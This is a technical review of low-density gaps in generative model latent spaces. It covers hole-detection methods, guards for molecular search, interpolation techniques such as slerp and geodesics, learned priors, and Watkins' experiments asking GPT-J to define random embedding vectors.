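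Part of the problem is the density test's formula, which computes the negative log density under each training item's cloud and then averages the results. Computing the negative log density under the aggregate posterior requires averaging the densities before taking the logarithm.

This matters most in a gap. In the earlier example with clusters of 0s and 1s, the formula gives 5.9 at the midpoint and 11.8 at either centre (leaving out a constant), so the gap appears to have the best support. The correct order gives 5.9 at the midpoint and 0.7 at the centres.

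### Are holes everywhere?

Li and colleagues conclude that holes are densely distributed throughout the latent space. Their rule for finding holes makes this hard to judge. Let Q1 be the value that a quarter of the rates of change fall below, and Q3 the value that three quarters fall below. A rate counts as a hole if it exceeds

Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

This rule compares each rate with the others from the same model. If a decoder's output changed a thousand times more slowly everywhere, the program would still find the same holes. How many it finds depends on the shape of the distribution of rates, and any skewed distribution produces some:

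| distribution of the rates | share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| uniform | 0% |
| Gaussian | 0.35% |
| absolute value of a standard Gaussian | 1.6% |
| exponential | 4.8% |
| log-normal (the logarithm is standard Gaussian) | 7.8% |

The search needed between 86 and 150 paths on average to find 200 holes, or 1.3 to 2.3 holes per path. If each path had about 100 points, 1.3 to 2.3 per cent of points were holes. A smooth decoder with moderately skewed rates would produce that many holes. The rule is even less informative for finished sentences. Most tiny steps leave a sentence unchanged, so Q1 and Q3 are both zero and every step that changes a word counts as a hole.

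The holes also looked clustered, but the program searched small boxes and started new paths from holes it had already found. A better test would set a fixed limit on the output change and compare the number of holes near training data with the number far from it.

Li and colleagues also report that models with denser holes wrote sentences with higher perplexity. Within each dataset, the rank correlation between the number of paths needed and the perplexity was −0.70 or stronger. But each correlation rests on only five models, too few for anything short of a perfect rank correlation to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. A model that is better overall could also have fewer holes and write better sentences without one causing the other.

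### Where the encoder puts unfamiliar images

An encoder can also place images unlike its training data in low-density regions. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, trained a VAE only on images of the digits 0 and 1, using the surface of a sphere as its latent space. The two digits formed separate clusters. When the encoder received images of 9s, it put many of them in the gap between the clusters.

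Unfamiliar inputs tend to land in gaps when the model confines all inputs to a limited region, such as the sphere, because that leaves few other places for them. They don't always land in gaps in other models. In an ordinary VAE trained on all the digits, the encoder put some unfamiliar images as far as seven standard deviations from the centre of the prior and others close to it.

A sphere is impractical for latent spaces with many coordinates, so Glazunov and Zarras also built VAEs with a flat latent space and a limit on the encoder's Lipschitz constant. If pixel values are bounded, such an encoder can only map images to a bounded region. To test an image x, they draw several latent points from its cloud q(z|x) and take the standard deviation of log p(x|z) across them. They call this the hole indicator because a large value suggests that the decoder's output changes a lot within the cloud.

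The table compares it with two other scores. One is the image's estimated log-likelihood under an ordinary VAE, where a low value marks an image as unfamiliar. The other adjusts the likelihood for how well the image compresses. Each number is the probability, in per cent, that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50.

| training images | unfamiliar images | likelihood | likelihood adjusted for compression | hole indicator |
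|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | clothing | 99.99 | 0.00 | 99.87 |
| clothing | MNIST digits | 54.03 | 99.17 | 99.69 |
| CIFAR10 | house numbers | 61.08 | 95.87 | 91.76 |

Only the hole indicator did well in all three cases. That makes it useful, but doesn't prove that the images were in holes. With Gaussian pixel errors of spread σₓ, moving the latent point by a small step δ changes log p(x|z) by about

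(x − f(z)) · J(z)δ / σₓ²

The change can be large because the decoder is steep, with a large Jacobian J(z), or because its output f(z) doesn't resemble x. An unfamiliar image with a poor reconstruction could therefore score highly even where the decoder behaves normally.

Glazunov and Zarras also tried to test the role of holes by limiting the decoder's steepness, and found that detection got worse as the decoder got smoother. But limiting J(z) makes the score respond less to every move in latent space, whether or not there is a hole, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

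### When a search leaves the training data

Low-density regions matter in practice for molecular design. Chemists can write a molecule as a SMILES string, a sequence of characters with strict rules for things like brackets and bonds. *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016) describes training a model on these strings and then searching its latent space for molecules with a desired property. The paper warns that a plain autoencoder may have large "dead areas" that decode to invalid strings, so it uses a VAE instead.

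Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, found that a VAE still produced invalid molecules when the search tried latent points far from the training data. The search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of molecules it has already tried and picks points that might score higher. Unexplored regions can look promising because little is known about them. Adding a constraint to the search produced many more valid molecules.

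Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, used the decoder itself as a guard. Their program switches off randomly chosen units in the decoder, which gives many slightly different versions of it. It then measures how much these versions disagree at a latent point z:

M(z) = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

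Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose one version of the decoder is certain that the next symbol is C and another is certain that it is O. Their average is 50–50, which has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Each version alone has an entropy of zero, so M, the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, is 0.69. If both versions give 50–50, the two entropies are equal and M is zero. M therefore measures disagreement between versions of the decoder and excludes uncertainty that they share.

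Exact calculation is infeasible for whole molecules because strings of up to 120 characters from 34 symbols, plus padding, allow about 10¹⁸⁵ possibilities. Notin and colleagues instead sampled strings that the decoder was likely to produce and corrected for the resulting bias. They rejected latent points whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, such as the 95th or 99th percentile for the training data, and compared this with rejecting points with a low prior density. The table gives the share of valid outputs.

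| task | no guard | prior density | decoder uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic expressions | 77% | 76% | 98% |
| molecules, search bound 5 | 22% | 30% | 33% |
| molecules, search bound 10 | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| molecules, search bound 15 | 1% | 1% | 5% |

Decoder uncertainty worked best in every test, but it only slightly outperformed prior density in the narrowest molecule search. In the widest search, 19 out of 20 outputs were still invalid. The estimation method also matters. A simpler version that treated the characters as independent reached 96 per cent validity for the short arithmetic expressions, but for molecules at bounds 5 and 15 it was no better than using no guard.

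Other decoders avoid invalid molecules by building them from known chemical fragments, but the results can still be unsuitable. With such a decoder and no guard, only 1 per cent of the top ten molecules passed filters for unstable, reactive or otherwise unsuitable compounds. The share rose to 82 per cent with the prior-density guard and 89 per cent with the decoder-uncertainty guard. The prior-density guard kept the search closer to familiar molecules, and its best acceptable molecule scored 3.0 on the target property, compared with 7.7 for the decoder-uncertainty guard.

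These rates come from small models from 2021. Kalinin (2026) makes the broader point that decoders with built-in chemical rules produce fewer invalid outputs, but do not ensure that the training data support every latent point or that predictions of a molecule's properties are accurate there. He also cautions against concluding that a search favors gaps because it proposes some points in them. That conclusion requires knowing what share of all available points lies in gaps.

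### What each measure detects

Kalinin shows four maps of the same two-dimensional MNIST model. The first shows where the encoder places the centres of the training images' clouds. The second colours each latent point by the digit that a separate classifier assigns to the decoded image, and the third shows the classifier's confidence. The fourth shows the ratio of the prior density to the density of the cloud centres at each point, on a logarithmic scale.

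The density-ratio map shows where the model would generate images more often than the training data justify, while the classifier-confidence map shows whether an image is easy to recognise as a digit. Low confidence could result from a blend, from blur or from some other defect, and high confidence doesn't mean that the image resembles any training example. A generated molecule or microscope image may be recognisable but physically impossible.

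The table shows some of these differences for the example with 0s and 1s. The values are for the decoder that minimizes squared error, whose output doesn't depend on z₂ because that coordinate carries no information. The rate of change is per unit of z₁, in multiples of the distance between the average 0 and the average 1.

| latent point | aggregate posterior density | prior density divided by posterior density | rate of change | decoded image |
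|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0) | 0.28 | 0.35 | almost 0 | a clear 1 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.007 | 22 | 0.18 | 99% 1, 1% 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.0016 | 100 | 6.1 | an even blend |
| (0.96, 5) | 0.000001 | 0.35 | almost 0 | a clear 1 |

All the measures in the table flag the blend at (0, 0). At (0.2, 0), the density ratio indicates poor support, although the image is almost a perfect 1. The point (0.96, 5) has by far the lowest posterior density, but its ratio looks normal because the prior and posterior densities fall by the same factor between (0.96, 0) and (0.96, 5). The ratio can therefore identify regions that generation samples more often than training does, but not regions that both almost never sample, which a search for molecules may still reach.

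Decoder uncertainty could miss the blend, because M is zero if all versions of the decoder produce the same even mixture. In practice they might disagree, because training rarely reaches that point. The results of Notin and colleagues for molecules leave this open. Uncertainty clearly separated latent points far outside the prior from encoded training molecules, but its values for ordinary draws from the prior overlapped strongly with those for the training data. This is good evidence that uncertainty detects distant points, but little evidence that it detects gaps inside the prior.

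Anyone searching for new materials also needs to know where the desired property has been measured. Kalinin notes that a region may contain many training images but very few measurements of that property. None of the measures above would reveal this, because they concern only the images.

### Density changes with the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of latent space, so its value depends on how one measures that space. If a new coordinate stretches distances tenfold near some point, the density there falls to a tenth. Points keep the same ranking by density if the stretch is uniform, but the ranking can change if it is uneven.

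A change of coordinates can even remove a gap. In the example with two clusters, a new coordinate u can replace z₁, where u is the share of the aggregate posterior's probability at smaller values of z₁. A latent point with 30 per cent of the probability below it has u = 0.3. The aggregate posterior is uniform in u between 0 and 1, so no value of u has a lower density than any other. A new decoder can convert u back to z₁ and produce exactly the same images as the old one.

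The band with z₁ between −0.2 and 0.2 still contains 0.3 per cent of the encoded points, but its width has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.003, so the gap in density is no longer visible. The decoder has to pass through the same blends in this shorter distance, so its output changes abruptly. At the midpoint, its rate of change rises from 6.1 to about 1,500 times the distance between the digits.

The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, as long as we convert both distributions. At the midpoint, stretching changes the prior and posterior densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 100. The probability of a whole region doesn't change either.

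### Why a high likelihood does not mean familiar

The same difficulty affects the likelihood of an image. Suppose a model assigns equal density to every brightness x between 0 and 1 for a single pixel. Storing x² instead changes the density to 1/(2x), which is 5 for x = 0.1 and 0.56 for x = 0.9. The dark pixel now has nine times the density of the bright one, although neither has become more common. Glazunov and Zarras cite a result by Le Lan and Dinh that a suitable change of coordinates can give each point an arbitrary density, even when the model has learned the data distribution perfectly.

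They also cite earlier work by Nalisnick and colleagues, who found that VAEs, flow models and models that generate images pixel by pixel can assign high likelihoods to images unlike their training data. In the comparison of scores above, the likelihood from a VAE trained on clothing distinguished digits from clothing barely better than guessing, although likelihood worked almost perfectly when the two datasets were swapped.

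In a high-dimensional space, the point with the highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. *Automatic chemical design* used a latent space with 196 coordinates for one of its datasets. Draws from a standard Gaussian in that space lie about √196 = 14 units from the origin. The density at the origin is about e⁹⁸, or 10⁴², times higher than at that distance, but so little of the space is near the origin that a draw almost never lands there. A filter that accepts only latent points with a high prior density would therefore accept the origin, even if the encoder had never put a molecule near it.

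## Can a better path or a better prior avoid the low-density regions?

A better path can avoid a low-density region only if a route outside that region connects its endpoints. A better prior makes the model sample fewer points from the region, but any point there still decodes to the same output unless the decoder also changes.

### Straight lines in many dimensions

In a latent space with 512 coordinates and a standard Gaussian prior, a point's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 512 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. Most draws therefore lie about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the origin, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The midpoint of two draws has a variance of ½ in each coordinate, so it lies about √256 = 16 from the origin. Fewer than one draw in 10²² lies that close.

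Yet the prior density at the midpoint is about e¹²⁸, or 4 × 10⁵⁵, times higher than at the endpoints. The small volume at the midpoint's radius outweighs this higher density, as it did near the origin in the earlier example with 196 coordinates. A thin shell of radius 22.6 has about 10⁷⁷ times the volume of an equally thin shell of radius 16, so it holds about 2 × 10²¹ times as much probability despite its lower density. A GAN's generator is therefore trained almost entirely on latent vectors with lengths near 22.6.

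### Spherical interpolation

To keep the length of the latent point steady, White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, recommended spherical linear interpolation, or slerp:

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · b

Here θ is the angle between the latent points a and b. In 512 dimensions, two independent draws are usually within 5 degrees of perpendicular. With θ = 90°, the midpoint of the spherical path is 0.71a + 0.71b instead of the straight path's 0.5a + 0.5b, so its length is 22.6 instead of 16. The two midpoints differ only in their distance from the origin. In White's examples from a GAN, straight paths gave weak images near the middle, while spherical paths between the same endpoints did not.

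Slerp doesn't avoid gaps between clusters. Suppose the earlier example, with 0s centred at z₁ = −0.96 and 1s at z₁ = +0.96, had 510 more coordinates that carry no information. Straight and spherical paths from z₁ = −0.96 to z₁ = +0.96 would both have z₁ = 0 at their midpoint, so both would decode to an even blend there. White himself warned that a latent space can contain "dead zones" even where the prior is high. To avoid them, he encoded 30,000 photographs that the model had not trained on and moved between neighbouring encoded points.

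Slerp is also only approximately right. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that it preserves the Gaussian distribution of the latent points only in the limit of many dimensions. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, give an exact correction, which they call LOL. A weighted sum of independent standard Gaussian points has variance Σwₖ² in each coordinate, so they divide by its square root:

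z = Σ wₖxₖ / √(Σ wₖ²)

Unlike slerp, this works for any number of points. For two perpendicular points of equal length, it follows the same arc as slerp but at a different pace. A quarter of the way along, it has turned 18 degrees, while slerp has turned 22.5.

Bodin and colleagues used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1 to compare the methods on 1,250 pairs of photographs. Both photographs in a pair came from the same class. Accuracy is the share of intermediate images that a separate classifier assigned to the pair's class. Norm-aware optimisation is an earlier method that searches for a path through latent vectors of likely length.

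| method | accuracy | Fréchet distance | time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | 3.9% | 199 | 0.006 s |
| slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 | 0.009 s |
| norm-aware optimisation | 62.1% | 46.0 | 30 s |
| LOL | 67.4% | 38.9 | 0.006 s |

Correcting the length accounts for nearly all of the improvement. LOL's small lead over slerp could come partly from how it spaces points along the path, because its point a quarter of the way along lies closer to the nearer photograph than slerp's does.

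A likely length isn't enough, however. Bodin and colleagues also gave two image models an array of identical numbers, scaled to the most likely length. Neither model produced a plausible image from it, though random arrays of the same length worked. The most probable point of the Gaussian also failed.

### Interpolating between real photographs

Interpolating between two photographs with a diffusion model requires noise arrays that would produce them. A procedure called inversion finds these arrays by running the denoising steps in reverse. The arrays it finds are not quite Gaussian, and this affects the images in between. *NoiseDiffusion* (2024) reports noticeable artefacts when slerp is used between natural photographs, but none when it is used between images the model had generated.

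Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 photographs and tested whether the numbers in each resulting array looked like Gaussian draws. Many arrays failed badly even though they reproduced their photographs well. Leaving those out avoided many of the poor intermediate images, so a good reconstruction alone doesn't show that an array is a suitable endpoint. One can also stop the inversion at a lower noise level. Slerp's Gaussian assumption no longer holds there, but according to *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025), slerp typically works better at moderate noise levels.

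Averaging many photographs makes the problem worse. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, write each inverted array as random noise plus a small bias d that all the arrays share. Averaging N arrays shrinks the noise by a factor of √N but leaves the bias unchanged. Restoring the usual length then multiplies everything by about √N, which gives

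rescaled average ≈ √N · d + noise

With 64 photographs, a bias of 0.02 in each number grows to about 0.16.

To find where the damage arises, Landolsi and Kahl added an offset to part of the initial noise, and then added the same offset to the finished compressed array just before decoding. In the compressed array, the effect was hardly noticeable until the offset was quite large, so the sensitive part is the network that estimates the noise rather than the autoencoder's decoder.

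Their correction subtracts each channel's mean before rescaling and adds the averaged means back afterwards. They tested it on averages of up to 64 photographs from ten classes. Image quality fell dramatically as the number of photographs grew, but much less with the correction. Like slerp and LOL, the correction gives the trained networks more suitable points without changing the networks.

### Measuring a path by its outputs

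Instead of correcting lengths in latent space, one can measure how far the output moves. For a small step δ, the output changes by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. The squared length of this change is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which converts small latent steps into distances between outputs. For the two-pixel decoder from earlier, at the point (1, 2), it is:

| | z₁ | z₂ |
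|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| z₂ | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The step (0.1, 0.1) changes the output by √(0.01 × (0.40 + 2 × 0.22 + 0.13)) ≈ 0.098, while (0.1, −0.1) changes it by 0.03. The steps are equally long in latent space, but the first has more than three times the effect.

A geodesic is the path with the smallest total of these distances. A program can find one by representing the path as a flexible curve and adjusting it to minimize the sum of squared output changes between successive points. This also spaces the points so that the output changes at a constant rate.

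*Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) compared geodesics with straight lines in a VAE trained on 0s and 1s. The straight path switched abruptly between the digits, while the geodesic changed more smoothly. But spacing points evenly by output distance can make a path look smoother without making its images more realistic. In the earlier strip between two prototypes, the 13 points were evenly spaced in latent space, and only one image was a blend. If we space them evenly by output distance instead, each step changes the mixture by 8 percentage points, and nine images are blends.

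### Why the decoder's uncertainty has to count

A geodesic, the shortest path through the decoder's outputs, may cross a gap in the data. Suppose the data form a ring of radius 1 and the decoder fills in the middle smoothly, preserving ordinary distances. The path between opposite points is π ≈ 3.14 long around the ring, but 2 across the centre. Distances in the middle would have to be more than 1.57 times as long for the geodesic to follow the ring.

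Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, describes a worse case, in which the decoder's output returns to a constant far from the data. The Jacobian there is almost zero, so moving through that region adds almost no length, and the shortest path leaves the data as if by "teleport". He argues that the metric has to become large away from the data, but that normal training favours smooth decoders, whose metric stays small there.

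Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore use the decoder's uncertainty as well. Some VAE decoders return a spread σ(z) for each pixel along with the average image μ(z). Averaged over the pixel noise, the metric becomes

M = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

where Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of μ and σ. The second term depends on how fast the spread changes, so a constant spread adds nothing to the length of a path, however large it is. When they looked at publicly available VAE programs, Arvanitidis and colleagues found that many fixed the spread at 1 everywhere. Training σ as an ordinary network doesn't solve the problem either, because training reaches only the regions with data, and the values elsewhere are arbitrary.

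Their solution is to calculate the inverse variance from the distances to a set of centres cₖ placed among the encoded data:

1/σ²(z) = Σ wₖ exp(−λₖ‖z − cₖ‖²) + ζ

The weights wₖ are positive and ζ is a small constant. With one centre, w = 100, λ = ½ and ζ = 0.01, the spread σ is 0.1 at the centre, 0.9 at distance 3, 4.8 at distance 4 and almost 10 at distance 5, and it levels off at 10 further out. A path that leaves the data gets longer because it has to cross the steep rise in σ on the way out and on the way back. Beyond the rise, σ is nearly constant and again adds almost no length.

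Hauberg tested this with 200 points on a ring, embedded in 1,000 dimensions with some noise. The correct geodesics were arcs of the ring. The three autoencoders in the table share the same μ, so only their treatment of uncertainty differs. The Gaussian process is a statistical model built so that its uncertainty grows away from the data. The last column gives the average Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

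| model | correlation between estimated and true path lengths | distance from the true path |
|---|---|---|
| autoencoder without uncertainty | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE with an ordinary network for σ | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE with σ based on distance to centres | 0.983 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.86 |

A distance-based network for σ reduced the error by 72 per cent, while an ordinary network made no difference. This improvement barely shows in the correlations, because a path across the hole also gets longer as its endpoints move apart.

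Geodesic distances can be useful even if nobody looks at the paths. Arvanitidis and colleagues used k-means to group encoded MNIST digits, three digit classes at a time. Using geodesic instead of straight-line distances raised the F-measure, a score for how well the groups match the true digits, from 78 to 94 per cent for 0, 1 and 2, from 78 to 90 for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65 to 81 for 5, 6 and 9.

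*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that geodesics in VAEs trained on faces and house numbers were close to straight lines, and concluded that the models represent these images with surprisingly little curvature. Hauberg thinks this flatness came from using only the decoder's average image and ignoring its uncertainty.

Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024) say in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* that methods using the distance-based spread tend to break down when the latent space has more than a handful of dimensions. They instead train several decoders with one encoder and use the disagreement between the decoders. At each step along a path, they compare the output of one randomly chosen decoder with the next output of another. Disagreement therefore adds a penalty at every step, even where it is constant, so a path can't avoid the penalty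 by crossing into a region where disagreement has levelled off. However, dividing the path into more steps gives disagreement more weight relative to the change in the average image, so the number of steps affects which path is best.

*Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) points out that geodesics based on the decoder's variance typically stay near the data but not on it, and proposes restricting them to a learned surface. All of these methods choose a path through an existing latent space. Improving σ or adding decoders makes the path better, but doesn't correct the average image in a gap.

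### When there is no way round

A path between opposite points on a ring can follow the data around it, but a path between two separate clusters has to cross the gap. In the example with 0s and 1s, every continuous path between the clusters crosses z₁ = 0, where the decoder returns an even blend of the two digits whatever the other coordinates are. Assigning more length to the gap increases the distance between the digits, but the shortest path still crosses it.

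With more clusters, a path may be able to avoid a large gap by going through a third cluster. If 4s border on 9s, and 9s on 7s, a path from a 4 to a 7 could pass through the 9s. It still has to cross the two borders, but at better places. In their later work on distances, Syrota and colleagues observed a geodesic that crossed the borders between digits where training had covered them well and the decoders' uncertainty was low. Such a path consists mostly of realistic images, but someone who wants to see a 4 turn directly into a 7 might not want the 9s.

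### Changing where new samples come from

Generation doesn't need a path, so it can skip a gap. The simplest change is truncation, which moves latent points towards the centre, for example by multiplying them by a number ψ below 1. StyleGAN users usually apply it to the list w, moving it towards the average list. Truncation avoids unusual points in the tails, where outputs are often poor, but it also reduces variety.

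Truncation can make things worse if the centre is a gap. The table uses two earlier examples, the two prototypes centred at ±0.94 and the rare class that makes up 5 per cent of the data but sits in the tail of the prior.

| source of latent points | share in the gap between prototypes | share from the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| standard Gaussian | 10% | 0.2% |
| standard Gaussian with ψ = 0.7 | 15% | 0.003% |
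| mixture fitted to the encoded data | 0.7% | 5% |

The last row replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a learned one, here a mixture of two Gaussians that matches the aggregate posterior. For the 0s and 1s, the KL term totals 1.27 under the standard Gaussian. About 0.69 of that is the information needed to tell the digits apart, and the remaining 0.58 comes from the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the standard Gaussian. A prior equal to the aggregate posterior removes the mismatch without losing any information.

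Fitting the mixture after training doesn't change the decoder. Points between the clusters still decode to blends, but the model rarely draws them. Learning the prior during training also changes the encoder and decoder, because the encoder no longer has to fit its clouds to a standard Gaussian. However, *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) notes that learning the prior can make the latent coordinates even less well determined.

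The number of components also matters. With too few, one wide Gaussian may cover two clusters and the gap between them. With one component for each training image, the prior is exactly the aggregate posterior, but each sample then comes from a single image's posterior and decodes to little more than a reconstruction of that image.

### A second model trained on encoded data

Latent diffusion replaces the mixture with a much more flexible prior, a diffusion model that generates compressed arrays for an autoencoder's decoder. Developers train the autoencoder first, then keep it fixed while training the diffusion model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each array has four channels and an eighth of the image's resolution in each direction, so a 512 by 512 pixel colour image shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

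Because the second model learns where the encoded images lie, the autoencoder needs only a weak KL term. In the calculation with two prototypes and very weak regularisation (R = 10,000), a standard Gaussian prior put 4 per cent of new points in the transition region. A second model that matched the encoded data exactly would put only 0.0004 per cent there, although the decoder would still turn those points into the same blends.

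In practice, the second model doesn't match the data exactly. Because it is a continuous generator, it has to connect separate clusters by producing some arrays that lie between them, and its other arrays can be slightly wrong too. A decoder trained only on arrays from its own encoder may decode these arrays poorly.

### Decoders that tolerate imperfect latent points

One solution is to add noise to the encoded arrays while training the decoder. Suppose a latent coordinate has a spread of only 0.1 in the encoded data, while the second model's errors in it have a spread of 0.3. An ordinary decoder multiplies the coordinate by c to produce some detail of the image, so the errors in that detail have a spread of 0.3c. For noisy inputs, the best linear decoder reduces the multiplier to

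c × 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.1c

With this decoder, the typical error in generated images falls from 0.3c to 0.095c. But it reconstructs a perfectly encoded image with an error of 0.09c, where the ordinary decoder had none. Training a decoder to tolerate errors can therefore improve generated images while making reconstructions worse, so a developer who chose an autoencoder only by its reconstruction error might pick one that generates worse images.

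This remedy changes the decoder, and so do recent attempts to give autoencoders a better-shaped latent space. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) treats the latent vector at each position as a point on a sphere. The generator then moves from noise to data along spherical paths, so the vectors keep the same length. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) also uses a spherical latent space, and shows a smooth interpolation between the depth maps of two completely different scenes. As with geodesics, a smooth series doesn't prove that the images in the middle are realistic.

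*Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) offers a harder test by interpolating between noise arrays along straight lines, which slerp was meant to replace. It uses another autoencoder, called SVG, instead of a VAE. The images remained natural, while those from comparable models with VAEs deteriorated. This comparison is based on visual inspection of example images. The test also involves both the diffusion model and the decoder, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to the tolerance of straight-line interpolation.

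Training a decoder to tolerate noise doesn't close a gap between clusters. In the example with prototypes at ±0.94, each cloud has a variance of 1/9. If training adds noise with the same variance before decoding, the best decoder changes more gradually and the transition region becomes twice as wide. A second model that reproduced the original encoded data exactly would then produce points in that region 2 per cent of the time instead of 0.7 per cent.

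## Do language models behave the same way between and beyond their embeddings?

Language models behave similarly. Their output often switches abruptly between two embeddings and tends to become generic far from all of them. But they were not trained to handle such points, so their output there is weak evidence of what they have learned about the world.

### Asking GPT-J to define invented words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The network's layers process these vectors to predict the next token. They can also process a vector that is not any token's embedding, so a researcher can insert an invented vector into a prompt and ask the model to define it.

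Giving a language model an arbitrary vector in place of a token embedding resembles decoding a latent point drawn from a VAE's prior, but a language model has no such prior, and nobody designed it for such inputs. GPT-J, an older open model, has 50,257 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Training gradually changes these embeddings, but at any moment the network receives only those 50,257 vectors. If we take them as the reference distribution, the rest of the space is low-density, including the points right next to a token's embedding.

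Matthew Watkins explored this space in a series of blog posts, starting with *Mapping the semantic void* (Watkins, 2023). He drew 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the mean token embedding and asked GPT-J for a typical definition of each point.

Nearly all tokens lie about 1 from the mean and about 2 from the origin. Watkins described this as the intersection of two spherical shells. Commenters pointed out that any Gaussian cloud in a high-dimensional space looks like a shell from any reference point. The mean is 1.72 from the origin, and √(1.72² + 1²) ≈ 1.99, so a single round cloud centred on the mean accounts for both distances.

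A random point at distance r from the mean is the sum of the mean embedding, which has length 1.72, and a random vector of length r that is nearly perpendicular to it. The random vector's share of the point's squared length is therefore r²/(r² + 1.72²). The table lists this share with the definitions that Watkins found.

| distance from the mean | random share | common definitions |
|---|---|---|
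| 0 | 0% | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | 8% | a member of a group or organisation |
| 1 | 25% | mostly group members, with some definitions about authority, states of being or being able to do something |
| 5 to 10 | 89–97% | the greatest variety, including small round objects, holes, religious groups and royalty |
| beyond 500 | almost 100% | a member of a group with some common characteristic |

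The variety peaks at distances of 5 to 10 rather than at 1, where the real tokens are. Random points at distance 1 point in similar directions because the mean embedding accounts for three quarters of their squared length. At distance 10, the mean's share is almost zero.

### Paths between two tokens

In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins followed the straight path between every pair in a set of ten tokens, including "broccoli", "radio" and "DNA". On the path from "radio" to "laundry", GPT-J gave definitions about broadcasting up to the midpoint. At the next point it described a place where people buy and sell things, then a place where clothes are washed, and finally washing itself.

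Most paths had a hard border near the middle. In a few cases both tokens influenced the definition. Between "Laos" and "trumpet", GPT-J described a kind of trumpet used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. At other borders the definition was unrelated to either token. Between "Laos" and "purple", for example, GPT-J described a person proud of their wealth.

These borders may look sharper than they are, because always choosing the most probable word can hide a gradual change in the probabilities, as with the word-by-word VAE decoder. Measuring the probabilities along the path would show how sharp the change is.

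Watkins also moved each of the ten embeddings directly towards and away from the mean. The embedding for "broccoli" is about 1 from the mean, and GPT-J still defined it as a vegetable at distances from about 0.53 to 145. At 0.51, GPT-J defined it as a member of the British Royal Family. At 145.40 the definition was a green vegetable, but at 145.44 it was a member of a group with common attitudes and beliefs.

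Halfway between two tokens, each token's difference from the mean has only half its normal strength, which is roughly the strength at which a single token's definition turned generic. This helps to explain why the definitions at the midpoint are vague.

### An ontology or a default answer?

Watkins wrote that the pattern looked like a crude ontology, a scheme of the basic kinds of things that exist. The frequent references to groups and their members reminded him of set theory. He didn't claim to have an explanation and asked readers for suggestions.

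A simpler possibility is that GPT-J gives a default answer when the vector contains no usable information about the word. One can test this by asking it to define an empty string, which doesn't require inventing a vector. If the definitions about group members come from a map of concepts around the mean embedding, there is no particular reason to expect them in response to an empty string.

In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), Watkins extended the experiments to 15 other open base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. He lists the empty-string definitions from 13 of the 16 models, and all 13 describe a person who is, or is not, a member of something. The base version of GPT-4 answered "A person who is not a member of the clergy". With some randomness in its choice of words, it also gave definitions involving small round pieces of metal and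 objects with holes in them.

So definitions about group members and small round things both appear even without an unusual vector. Random vectors may push a model towards one of its default answers, much as random word choice does. GPT-3 gave similar definitions for "glitch tokens", strings so rare in the training data that their embeddings probably moved little from their random starting values.

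The default also depends on the prompt. When Watkins changed the prompt to "According to the dictionary", about 90 per cent of the definitions at distance 0.1 from the mean were "to be" or "to become", instead of describing a person outside a group. Further out, many of the earlier themes returned. But he only prompted the model for definitions, so his results can't show whether the themes come from how the model represents the world in general or from the style of dictionaries.

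Very specific answers, such as the non-Mormons in the title of *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, may come from choosing the most probable word at each step. As a commenter on it argued, each word can be an obvious continuation even if the whole phrase is rare. A result for GPT-4 fits this account, since the model had few likely continuations after "Church". When the prompt contained the start of a definition of the empty string, up to "a member of the Church", over 30 per cent of the completions named the Mormon church and almost all the others named the Church of England.

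The models may agree because they were trained on similar text. Another commenter reported that cosmo-1b, a small model trained mostly on synthetic text, defined the empty string as "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is one answer from one model, but it suggests that language models don't all share the same default. Nobody has explained why holes and small round things are so common.

### The role of layer normalisation

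Several readers of the first post suspected that layer normalisation was involved. This operation rescales a vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, which would explain why length matters so little over a wide range. A random vector only 0.05 long produced varied definitions, and the vector for "broccoli" still produced a definition of broccoli after being stretched more than a hundredfold.

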